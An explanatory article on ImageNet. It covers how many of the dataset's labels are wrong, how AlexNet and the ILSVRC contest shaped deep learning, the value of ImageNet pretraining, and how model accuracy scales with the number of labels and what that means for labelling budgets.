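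The 1,281,167 training pictures come from ImageNet, with 732 to 1,300 in each class. The organisers collected another 150,000 pictures by the same method and divided them at random into 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. They keep the test labels secret, so researchers usually measure accuracy on the validation pictures. Most checks of ImageNet's labels have used the validation pictures too.

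The ancestor rule did not prevent every overlap. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, and so are "laptop" and "notebook". Animal classes are a particular problem because ImageNet's creators did not consult wildlife experts. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists helped review the 269 wild-animal classes and judged that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with other classes.

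### How many labels are wrong?

To measure ImageNet's accuracy, Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check every picture in 80 randomly chosen mammal and vehicle classes, ranging from general to specific. They reported that 99.7% of the pictures matched their class. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures themselves and found five errors, so 99.7% of those labels were also correct. On its 2009 poster, the ImageNet team more cautiously put accuracy at over 97%.

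In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) blamed many errors on asking the original workers about one label at a time. A worker shown a feather boa and asked whether it is a quill may well say yes, but would probably say no if "feather boa" were also an option.

To give people that choice, they had six image models propose labels for each validation picture. They kept the original label without asking anyone when all six models agreed with it, which left 24,889 pictures to check. Five people saw each of these with up to eight candidate labels side by side and answered yes, no or maybe to each label. A statistical model then combined the answers, giving less weight to people who made more mistakes. For animals, the original label also counted as a sixth vote, because many of those labels drew on expert websites.

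The new labels, called ReaL, cover 46,837 pictures, and the original label was acceptable for 90.02% of them. Another 3,163 pictures ended up with no new label. If those also count as errors, 15.7% of the original labels were wrong. The method could still miss some errors, because models trained on ImageNet's labels may have learned to predict the same wrong labels.

To save effort, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked only the 5,440 pictures for which a trained network predicted a different class with high confidence. For each picture, five Mechanical Turk workers decided whether it showed the labelled class, the predicted class, both or neither. For 2,916 pictures, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers chose the original label alone.

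This count leaves out errors that the network did not flag. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged pictures, spending an average of 67 seconds on each instead of the workers' 5, they found a problem with 16%. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true error rate closer to 20%. But in more than half of these cases the picture showed both classes, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong. Excluding such cases, the experts rejected 6.9% of the unflagged labels and 28.3% of the flagged ones, or about 9% of the whole set.

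The most thorough relabelling so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026. They covered all 50,000 validation pictures and drew a box round each object from the 1,000 classes that a person would notice straight away. Their counts divide the pictures as follows:

| What the picture shows | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One listed class, and the original label names it | 28,685 | 57.4% |
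| Several listed classes, and the original label names one of them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One listed class, but the original label names another | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several listed classes, but the original label names none of them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No listed class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows, for pictures with a wrong label, add up to 12%. The two rows for pictures with several classes add up to 33.3%, and for most of these the original label is correct but incomplete.

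At a 12% error rate, the 1,500 test pictures would have contained about 180 wrong labels rather than five. The most likely explanation for the gap is that someone who sees a picture with its label tends to accept any plausible answer, while someone who has studied all the similar classes does not. The rule about noticeable objects may also make ReImageNet too strict, since a correct label for something tiny could count as wrong. Pictures of several objects do not explain the gap, because an incomplete label is not an error in either count. Differences between the pictures do not explain it either, because the organisers split the validation and test sets at random.

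The two full relabellings agree fairly well on the number of errors but much less on which labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared them and got error rates of 15.7% for ReaL and 11.1% for ReImageNet, after setting aside pictures that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about. They gave the same verdict on the original label for 86% of pictures and different verdicts for the other 14%. If both reject the label of x% of the pictures, then

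(15.7 − x) + (11.1 − x) = 14

which gives x = 6.4. So both relabellings reject the original label for only about 6% of the validation set. For the rest of the disputed pictures, the answer depends on whose judgement one trusts.

None of these teams relabelled the training pictures by hand. Beyer and colleagues expect similar errors there, because the same process produced those labels.

### Why the rules kept changing

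Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague trained seven annotators instead of using crowd workers. The annotators were aged 16 to 50, included geologists, dog enthusiasts and car enthusiasts, and where possible worked on subjects they knew. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the team divided them into 97 groups of related classes. For each picture, the annotation program showed the 20 classes that an image model ranked most likely, with examples of each.

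The original workers started from a definition and looked for pictures that fitted it, whereas ReImageNet's annotators first looked through the pictures in a class and then wrote a definition to fit them. The official definition of the class "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to spikes of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn, on the cob or in other forms. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The team usually changed the name or definition of such a class rather than throw out its pictures.

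Volkov and colleagues had already studied ImageNet's faults and expected to settle the rules before starting, but the annotators kept finding cases that the rules did not cover. At first, annotators had to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how long each annotator was willing to search. The team then limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. They chose to label the object but add a tag for imitations or reflections, which meant rechecking earlier pictures.

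The team also gave the same pictures to several annotators without telling them, to check whether they agreed. This exposed careless work and revealed more cases that the rules did not cover.

Comparing the annotators' labels with a model's predictions revealed some mistakes that had gone unnoticed. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from earlier in the project, when the team had relabelled 625 classes. Annotators looked again at pictures where the team's label differed from the prediction of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both text and images. For each picture, they saw four possible answers without their sources: the team's label, the original ImageNet label, and the predictions of GPT-4o and another model. In about half of the cases with a single label, they either switched to GPT-4o's answer or added it to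 their own.

The test covered only disputed pictures, so the result does not mean that half of all the new labels were wrong. It does show that careful, trained people miss things that a model can catch. But they kept their own answer in the other half of cases, so the model could not have replaced them. Volkov and colleagues are now rechecking the whole validation set with suggestions from newer models, and expect only small changes.

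They conclude that a language model alone outperforms crowd workers who lack training or expertise, but their own figures do not clearly support this. Among pictures that show at least one listed class, the original labels are right 91.4% of the time by ReImageNet's standard, while GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, is right 77.6% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the model, however, because the workers only had to confirm a class that someone else had proposed.

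ReImageNet's annotators all come from Europe and had to learn about some objects, such as the abaya, from the internet. None of them is an expert on wildlife. They shared a definition of each class, so a mistake in one definition affects every picture of that class. Suggestions from models may also have influenced their choices, even though the models' names were hidden.

### What better labels do to the scores

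ReImageNet counts an answer as correct if it names any of the listed classes in the picture, which raises some models' scores much more than others'. On the pictures with at least one listed class, GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other language models that accept images gain between five and six points. EVA-02, a network fine-tuned on ImageNet's training labels, rises only from 91.33% to 91.38%, so its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7.

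EVA-02 probably gained so little because it had already learned the biases in the original labels. When a picture shows several objects, its original label usually depends on which search found it. More than three quarters of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct answers would match the original label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time, because it had learned to guess which of the correct answers was the original label.

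This makes progress on the original labels look larger than it was. Among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues compared, each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL, but among the stronger half it came with only 0.51. The best models also scored higher on ReaL than the original labels they learned from. Noisy Student scored 90.55%, compared with 90.02% for the original labels.

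Northcutt and colleagues found a stronger effect on a small set of pictures whose labels their workers had corrected. Of 34 models, NASNet ranked first on the original labels of these pictures but 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more thoroughly than small ones do.

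The selection method exaggerates this reversal. A picture entered the set only if ResNet-50 had flagged it and workers preferred ResNet-50's answer to the original label. This favours ResNet-50, which came second, and its close relative ResNet-18. On the whole validation set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

Wrong labels matter most among the pictures that models still fail on. Guo tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and found 1,892 validation pictures that all of them got wrong. ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about a few of these. Of the rest, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that the networks failed to name. A network could score better on the wrongly labelled pictures only by repeating ImageNet's mistakes.

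## Did ImageNet start the deep learning era?

When Li's team presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk. To draw attention to the dataset, Li turned it into a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), which ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin, and by 2014 almost every team was using networks of the same type. Many people date the current AI boom from that win. They disagree about how much the labels contributed, because cheap computing power and better training methods arrived at about the same time.

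### How the contest worked

Every team got the same 1.2 million labelled training pictures and unlabelled test pictures. The teams sent their programs' predictions to a server, which scored them. The organisers kept the test labels secret from 2011 on, which made it hard to tune a program to the test set.

The main score was top-5 error, so a program could name other objects in a picture without a penalty. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried top-1 error and hierarchical error, which treats confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

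The table shows the best results from teams that trained only on the contest's own pictures.

| Year | Winner | Approach | Top-5 error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Neural network | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Neural networks | 11.7% | 13.0% |
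| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Neural network | 6.7% | 7.3% |

Some of the classes changed in 2011 and 2012, so the first three rows are only roughly comparable. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) reports that the winning team's error in the last contest was 2.25%. ReImageNet's annotators judged a far larger share of the validation labels, 12%, to be wrong. If the test labels are about as inaccurate, the winning program's five guesses must often have included an image's incorrect label.

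A feature is a measurement that a program takes from a picture. NEC's 2010 entry computed its features with two existing formulas, SIFT and LBP. SIFT records the directions in which brightness changes around a point, and LBP records which neighbouring pixels are lighter or darker than the point. The program took these measurements all over the picture, combined them into one long list, and passed the list to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns how much weight to give each number. The labels affected only those weights, so more labels could not improve the formulas, which people had fixed in advance. A neural network also learns its features from the labels, so it can gain more from a million of them, but it has far more to learn.

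### Inside AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students at Toronto, where they worked with Geoffrey Hinton, a longtime advocate of neural networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network with eight layers of parameters. The first five are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters across their input and use the same parameters at every position. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours:

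96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 parameters

This layer turns 150,528 input numbers into 290,400 output numbers. If each output had its own parameter for each input, the layer would need about 44 billion parameters. Sharing parameters across positions in the image works because a pattern worth detecting in one corner of a photograph is usually worth detecting in another. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task fully, so a network needed built-in knowledge of this kind to make up for the missing data.

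The last three layers connect every input to every output and hold most of the 60 million parameters. The final layer produces the 1,000 class scores. Depth also mattered. Removing any of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about two percentage points, even though each convolutional layer holds no more than 1% of the parameters.

The team trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, graphics processing units (GPUs) sold for video games. Training took five to six days and went through the training set about 90 times. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, and he spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it. The cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, according to Understanding AI. If they were 200 times faster, a single training run without them would have taken about three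 years.

AlexNet also trained faster because of the function inside each artificial neuron. Its neurons output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged, whereas older networks used smooth curves that flatten out at the ends. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network with AlexNet's function reached a 25% training error six times faster than one with a smooth curve.

The network was so large that it overfitted even with 1.2 million labels. Choosing one class out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the labels supplied at most 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per parameter. Krizhevsky and colleagues used several methods to reduce the overfitting.

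One was augmentation. They shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random crops of 224 by 224, some of them mirrored. By their count, this gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture. Training made 90 passes through the data, so it used at most 90 of them. The versions are nearly identical, so they helped much less than 2,048 new photographs would have, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. They also shifted the colours to imitate changes in lighting, which lowered top-1 error by more than a percentage point.

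The other main method was dropout. Each time it processed a training picture, the program switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the fully connected layers, so that no neuron could depend on another always being active. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

AlexNet's 15.3% error in the 2012 contest came from an entry that used extra labels, so the usual comparison with the runner-up's 26.2% isn't quite fair. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five brought it down to 16.4%. To reach 15.3%, the team added two networks that had first been trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million pictures at the time. The five networks that used only the contest's data still beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points.

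### Where the human error rate comes from

After GoogLeNet reached an error of 6.7% in 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues measured how well people did on the same task. They built a page that showed a test picture next to a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class, and asked the annotator to choose five. One annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, at about a minute each, with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures was 6.8%. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures and had an error of 12.0% on 258 pictures, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet.

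The "human error rate" of 5.1% is one well-practised person's score. About 37% of that person's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not realising that a class was on the list. More study would have prevented many mistakes of both kinds. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, a problem that caused none of the annotator's mistakes.

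In early 2015, Microsoft announced that its researchers had reached an error rate of 4.94%, beating people for the first time. But the human error rate of 5.1% came from one person labelling 1,500 pictures, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so a lead of 0.16 points means very little. The 2.25% error rate reached in 2017 is clearly below the human rate.

### The case for the dataset

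A million labels did not produce a breakthrough by themselves. The winner's error fell by only 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and the best hand-designed entry in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Li wrote in her memoir, as quoted by Understanding AI, that if ImageNet was a bet, it was "time to start wondering if we'd lost".

AlexNet would have been much less impressive without so many labels, though. ResNet-50, a design from 2015, reached 56.4% top-1 accuracy with a tenth of the ImageNet-1k labels. On the 2010 contest's pictures, AlexNet reached 62.5% with all the labels, and the best published method with hand-designed features reached 54.3%. The comparison is rough because the test pictures and some of the classes differ, but it suggests that even a network three years newer than AlexNet would have done about as well with 120,000 labels as the old methods did with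 1.2 million. The old methods would also have lost accuracy with fewer labels, so a neural network might still have won a contest with fewer labels.

Older datasets were poor tests of what large networks could do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best error rate was already under 0.3%, close to human performance. Caltech-101 had so few pictures per class that the main difficulty was overfitting, and Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that a technique for fitting the training set faster, such as their new neuron function, does not address overfitting. ImageNet was hard enough and large enough for faster fitting to matter.

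ImageNet's large test set mattered less than its large training set. With 100,000 test images, Russakovsky and colleagues could place AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence, but a thousand images would have been enough to reveal its ten-point lead over the runner-up.

The dataset also motivated the Toronto team. According to Hsu, Sutskever believed that neural networks would improve with more data, saw ImageNet as the opportunity, and persuaded Krizhevsky to train a network on it.

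The contest then made the result hard to ignore. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and his collaborators. The stated reason was that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. That objection carried less weight against an entry that had beaten every hand-designed system on images whose labels were hidden from entrants. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in its first three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks.

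### What neural networks had already done

Convolutional networks were decades old when AlexNet appeared. *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, traces the basic design to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979 and notes that LeCun's team had been improving it since 1989. By the mid-1990s, banks were using LeCun's networks to process cheques. AlexNet had only one more layer than a seven-layer network LeCun described in 1998, but a thousand times as many parameters as that network's 60,000.

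Deep learning changed speech recognition before it changed vision, and did so without ImageNet. Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia GPUs in 2009, and *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts Microsoft's 2011 speech system as a breakthrough.

Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland also had a convolutional network trained on GPUs, called DanNet after its lead developer, Dan Cireşan. It won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, covering Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation (marking out regions of a picture) and medical images. Schmidhuber's 2014 survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, gives DanNet's error on the traffic signs as 0.56%, half that of the human test subjects and a sixth that of the best method without neural networks. In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks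 for Image Classification* that their networks could match people on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

Krizhevsky and colleagues described their network's split across two GPUs as somewhat similar to an earlier design by Cireşan's group. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), Schmidhuber also calls AlexNet and DanNet similar, although DanNet did not use AlexNet's faster neuron function.

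Hsu writes that DanNet's results came from smaller datasets and did not change the field of computer vision. Schmidhuber thinks they had more influence, and says that a conference paper on DanNet in July 2012 helped to publicise them. Either way, DanNet shows that deep networks could win image contests without ImageNet. But traffic signs come in a limited number of standard designs, made to be easy to recognise, so success with them left room to doubt that a network could learn to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

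### Data, computing power or algorithms?

The people involved disagree about what deserves the credit. Schmidhuber emphasises computing power. In 2010 his team set a record on MNIST by training an ordinary deep network on GPUs, using a method that dates from 1970. His 2014 survey suggests that better use of hardware had mattered more than better algorithms. Data may still have been needed, since the team also distorted the training digits to get more examples from the same labels.

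Hinton and his students wrote in the 2017 reprint that neural networks had needed far more labelled data and far more computation. They gave much of the credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks, but called the dataset from Li's team the "essential missing ingredient". Li has been more even-handed, saying in a 2024 interview at the Computer History Museum that neural networks, big data and GPU computing had come together for the first time. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, attribute much of the progress to researchers' pursuit of critical problems, which they call "north stars".

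Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms in object detection, where a program must find every object in an image and draw a box around it. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100% that is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 program scored 22.6%. When the team retrained it on the larger 2014 training set, it scored 26.3%, and their improved 2014 program scored 32.0% on the same data. The better program therefore added 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 from the extra data. However, these figures measure the effect of enlarging a dataset that was already large, so they cannot show what would have happened without one.

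Deep learning was under way before ImageNet influenced it, as the speech systems and DanNet show. ImageNet gave computer vision a test that neural networks could win decisively in 2012, using hardware that two students could afford. Without it, researchers would probably have switched to neural networks later, once somebody else had paid for a million labels.

### Reusing what the network learned

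ImageNet's labels also proved useful for other tasks. AlexNet's first layer has filters for edges and colours, and its last hidden layer summarises a picture in 4,096 numbers, which are often similar for two pictures of elephants in different poses. To reuse the network, a developer replaces the final layer, which scores the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with one for the new task's classes, then trains either the new layer alone or the whole network on the new labels.

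The AlexNet paper contains an early example of pretraining. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network on all 15 million ImageNet pictures, in 22,000 classes, and then fine-tuned it on the contest's 1,000 classes. Its top-5 error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a network trained only on the contest's pictures. The pretrained network also had an extra layer, which may explain part of the gain. This was an easy case for pretraining because both sets of pictures came from the same collection and the contest already had over a million labels.

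Object detection was a harder test, and a more useful one because boxes cost much more than class names. In 2014, adding the classification pictures to its training data raised the University of Amsterdam's detection score from 32.0% to 35.4%. Google also used the classification pictures and scored 43.9%, winning the part of the detection contest that allowed outside data. The best team without outside data scored 37.2%.

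By the late 2010s, most researchers started an object detector from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2019), Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár tested whether this was necessary. They trained detectors on COCO, some from ImageNet parameters and others from random ones. The pretrained detectors improved much faster at first, but the others caught up in accuracy when trained for longer. The randomly initialized detectors still caught up with only a tenth of COCO's training images, about 10,000. With about 1,000 images, the pretrained detectors were clearly better.

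The 10,000 COCO pictures supply about 77,000 boxes, each with a class name, because a COCO picture holds 7.7 labelled objects on average. Few projects with scarce labels have that many. In the species-naming task described earlier, where labels were scarcer, ImageNet pretraining more than doubled top-1 accuracy.

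## How much does a model improve when it gets more labels?

More labels usually make a model more accurate, but each new label tends to help less than the ones before it. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, going from 1% of the labels to 10% added 31 points of top-1 accuracy, while going from 10% to all of them added only 20.5. A learning curve shows how a model's performance changes with the number of training examples, and researchers usually describe it with one of two formulas.

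### A power law or a logarithm?

The power law describes how the error falls:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of labelled training examples. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, for example because some test labels are wrong. The rest, a × n^(−b), is the reducible error. The number a sets its size, and b sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured b for four kinds of task in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks of many sizes on subsets of the data, each roughly twice as large as the last, and kept the best network for each subset. This took about 50 years of GPU time. Most of their values for b fell between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better network designs lowered a but left b unchanged.

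Multiplying the number of labels by k multiplies the reducible error by k^(−b). Halving that error therefore takes 2^(1/b) times as many labels, which is about 7 times as many at b = 0.35 and 1,024 times as many at b = 0.1. The table applies this formula to some of the measured values of b.

| Task | b | Labels needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times as many |
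| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times as many |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times as many |
| German–English translation | 0.128 | 225 times as many |

The power law does not hold for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, the ImageNet networks of Hestness and colleagues did little better than guessing. That limit depends on the training method, since the ResNet-50 with 1% of the labels had only 13 pictures per class but was right a quarter of the time. With very large datasets, the curve should flatten as the error approaches c, but none of the real tasks reached that point.

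The logarithmic formula describes how accuracy rises:

accuracy = p + q × log₁₀(n)

Every tenfold increase in n adds q points, and p sets the starting level. This formula must fail when n is large enough, because accuracy cannot pass 100%, but over a limited range it looks almost the same as a power law with a small b. The ResNet-50 figures fit the power law better. Accuracy rose by 31 points with the first tenfold increase and 20.5 with the second, where a logarithm would have given equal gains. The error fell by similar proportions, 42% and 47%, as a power law would require.

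*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) proposes that the power law arises because a few situations in a task are common and a great many are rare. If a task instead had 100 equally common situations, and a network learned each one from a single example, the share still unlearned after n random examples would be about e^(−n/100), which is 37% after 100 examples and 0.7% after 500. This exponential fall is much faster than a power law. With the uneven mix, most new examples repeat situations the network has already learned, so the unlearned share shrinks only as a power law.

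No single formula relating performance to the number of labels fits every case. *How much data do you need?* (Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj, 2024) describes a comparison in which each formula either almost always overestimated the number of labels needed or almost always underestimated it, and none was best overall. The best formula can also depend on how performance is measured. When a model in *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) learned to rate charts from up to 2,442 examples, its agreement with human raters rose roughly logarithmically, while the size of its errors fell exponentially.

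### What 300 million automatic labels bought

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) noted in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that networks had grown while datasets had not. To test the effect of a far larger dataset, they used JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images, about 250 times as many as ImageNet-1k contains.

An algorithm, rather than people, chose the labels for these pictures. It started with over a billion pairs of pictures and labels, and used signals from web pages, the links between pages and users' feedback to select the 375 million labels it rated most reliable. These labels covered 18,291 classes. About 20% of the labels were still wrong, and the algorithm sometimes confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Sun and colleagues could not estimate how many correct labels were missing.

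"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" pretrained ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, on JFT-300M, using 50 GPUs for two months. Time constraints limited training to 36 million steps, or four passes through the pictures, instead of the planned 90 million, or about ten passes. The network was then fine-tuned on standard hand-labelled datasets. On ImageNet it reached 79.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained from random parameters. On COCO, a detector pretrained on ImageNet scored 34.3 in mean average precision, one pretrained on JFT-300M scored 36.7, and one pretrained on both scored 37.4.

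Networks were also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures, and their COCO scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, from 31.9 with 30 million to 36.8 with all 300 million. The number of classes mattered little, since the score was still 31.2 when the 30 million pictures were limited to classes that ImageNet also has. Larger networks gained more from the data. A 152-layer network improved by about 3 points over its ImageNet-pretrained version, and a 50-layer one by 1.87.

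The curve mixes the effect of more labels with the effect of more training. Each network made four passes over its subset, so the one with 30 million pictures took a tenth as many training steps as the one with 300 million. With ImageNet pretraining, increasing the number of passes from three to 150 raised the COCO score from 22.2 to 34.5, which is higher than the score from 30 million JFT pictures. The 300-million run was still improving when it stopped, and its score rose from 36.1 to 36.8 in the last 12 million steps. Sun and colleagues therefore believe they underestimated the value of data at every size. They may be right, but that doesn't show how steep the curve would be if every network had trained until it stopped improving.

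### From 3 billion pictures to 100 billion

Google later expanded the collection to nearly 3 billion pictures with about 30,000 classes and called it JFT-3B. Its labels came from a partly automatic process and were also noisy. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues used it to train networks with 5 million to 2 billion parameters in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021). The largest networks still improved when the training set grew from 1 billion to 3 billion pictures, but the small ones did not.

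The best network in "Scaling Vision Transformers" reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet-1k. With only ten hand-labelled pictures per class, or 10,000 in all, it reached 84.86%, while ResNet-50 reached 76.9% with all 1.28 million. Pretraining a much larger network on billions of cheap labels had removed most of the need for hand labels on this task.

JFT-3B also seems to have been better than JFT-300M for reasons other than size. Switching to it improved ImageNet accuracy by about one point, and the advantage appeared before the networks had trained on 300 million pictures. At that stage both networks were still seeing new pictures, so the extra size could not yet have helped.

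In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion pictures, each paired with text from its web page instead of a class label. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they gave every model the same amount of training, 100 billion examples, so the model with 1 billion pairs was trained on each pair 100 times. The table gives error rates for their largest model.

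| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object (ImageNet) | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Naming the place (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Dollar Street is a set of photographs of household items from around the world, and the model had to name the place each photograph came from. The last tenfold increase hardly helped on ImageNet but lowered the error on Dollar Street by more than five points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rare subjects that only the largest collection covers well. But when the model had to name the objects in Dollar Street instead, the same increase lowered the error by only 1.2 points.

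### When should a buyer stop?

If accuracy follows the logarithmic formula, each tenfold increase in labels raises accuracy by the same amount but costs ten times as much as the one before. Suppose each tenfold increase in boxes adds 5 points, and each box costs 9.6 cents to draw and check. Going from 10,000 boxes to 100,000 costs $8,640, or about $1,700 per point. Going from 100,000 to a million costs about $17,000 per point, and from a million to 10 million about $173,000.

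A buyer should stop when the next point costs more than it is worth. With n labels already bought, one more adds about q ÷ (2.3 × n) points, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. If a label costs u and a point is worth v, the buyer should stop at

n = q × v ÷ (2.3 × u)

If a point is worth $10,000 in this example, the buyer should stop at about 226,000 boxes, after spending $21,700. Under this curve, that total, u × n, does not depend on the price of a label, so a buyer who finds labels at half the price should buy twice as many.

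*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) reports how a model's performance changed with the number of labels and how many hours the labelling took. Student volunteers, paid by the hour, sorted webcam pictures of Mount Fuji into four classes, from a perfect view to a hidden mountain. The researchers then trained the same network on increasingly large random subsets of the labels. In the table, the hours for the smaller subsets are proportional shares of the total.

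| Labelled pictures | Hours of labelling | Accuracy | Extra hours per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 703 | 3 | 61.2% | – |
| 1,405 | 6 | 65.0% | 0.7 |
| 3,513 | 14 | 68.2% | 2.6 |
| 7,025 | 28 | 70.2% | 6.9 |
| 14,049 | 55 | 71.0% | 34 |

Each point gained in the last doubling took five times as many labels as in the doubling before, whereas on a logarithmic curve it would have taken twice as many. Unclear classes are probably part of the reason. When one of the researchers relabelled 232 pictures after three months, 54% of the labels changed. The volunteers matched that researcher's original labels 49% of the time with four classes, but 90% of the time when the classes were merged into good and poor views. A project in this position may gain more from clearer classes than from another 7,000 labels.

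The gain from more labels differs between common and rare classes, and an average score hides the difference. JFT-300M has over 2 million pictures of flowers but only 131 of train conductors. Enlarging it at random would take another 300 million pictures to add about 131 conductors, and the average score would hardly reflect them. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that a model's accuracy on a concept rises with the logarithm of how often that concept appears in its training data. Each class therefore has its own curve, and Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj give each class its own count in their formulas. If a wildlife project has far fewer pictures of wildcats than of foxes, it should keep paying for wildcat pictures long after more fox pictures are no longer worth the money.

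In safety-critical uses, the value of reducing error by one percentage point depends on the starting error rate. A screening test that misses 1% of cancers may be useless to a hospital that can accept at most 0.1%. Cutting the reducible error to a tenth takes 10^(1/b) times as many labels, which is about 720 times as many at b = 0.35 and ten billion times as many at b = 0.1. If the irreducible error, c, is above 0.1%, no number of labels is enough, and the developers need a better kind of scan or a doctor who checks the results.

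*How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) proposes a way to estimate, before spending the whole budget, how many labels a model needs. A hospital labels 15% to 30% of the images it planned to, fits a curve to the model's results, and calculates how many labels would reach its target and whether the curve levels off too low to reach it. For brain scans chosen at random, the paper predicted that 95% accuracy would take 1,800 labels. Raising the target from 90% to about 99.5% would take another 7,107 labels, more than the 5,000 training scans in the dataset.

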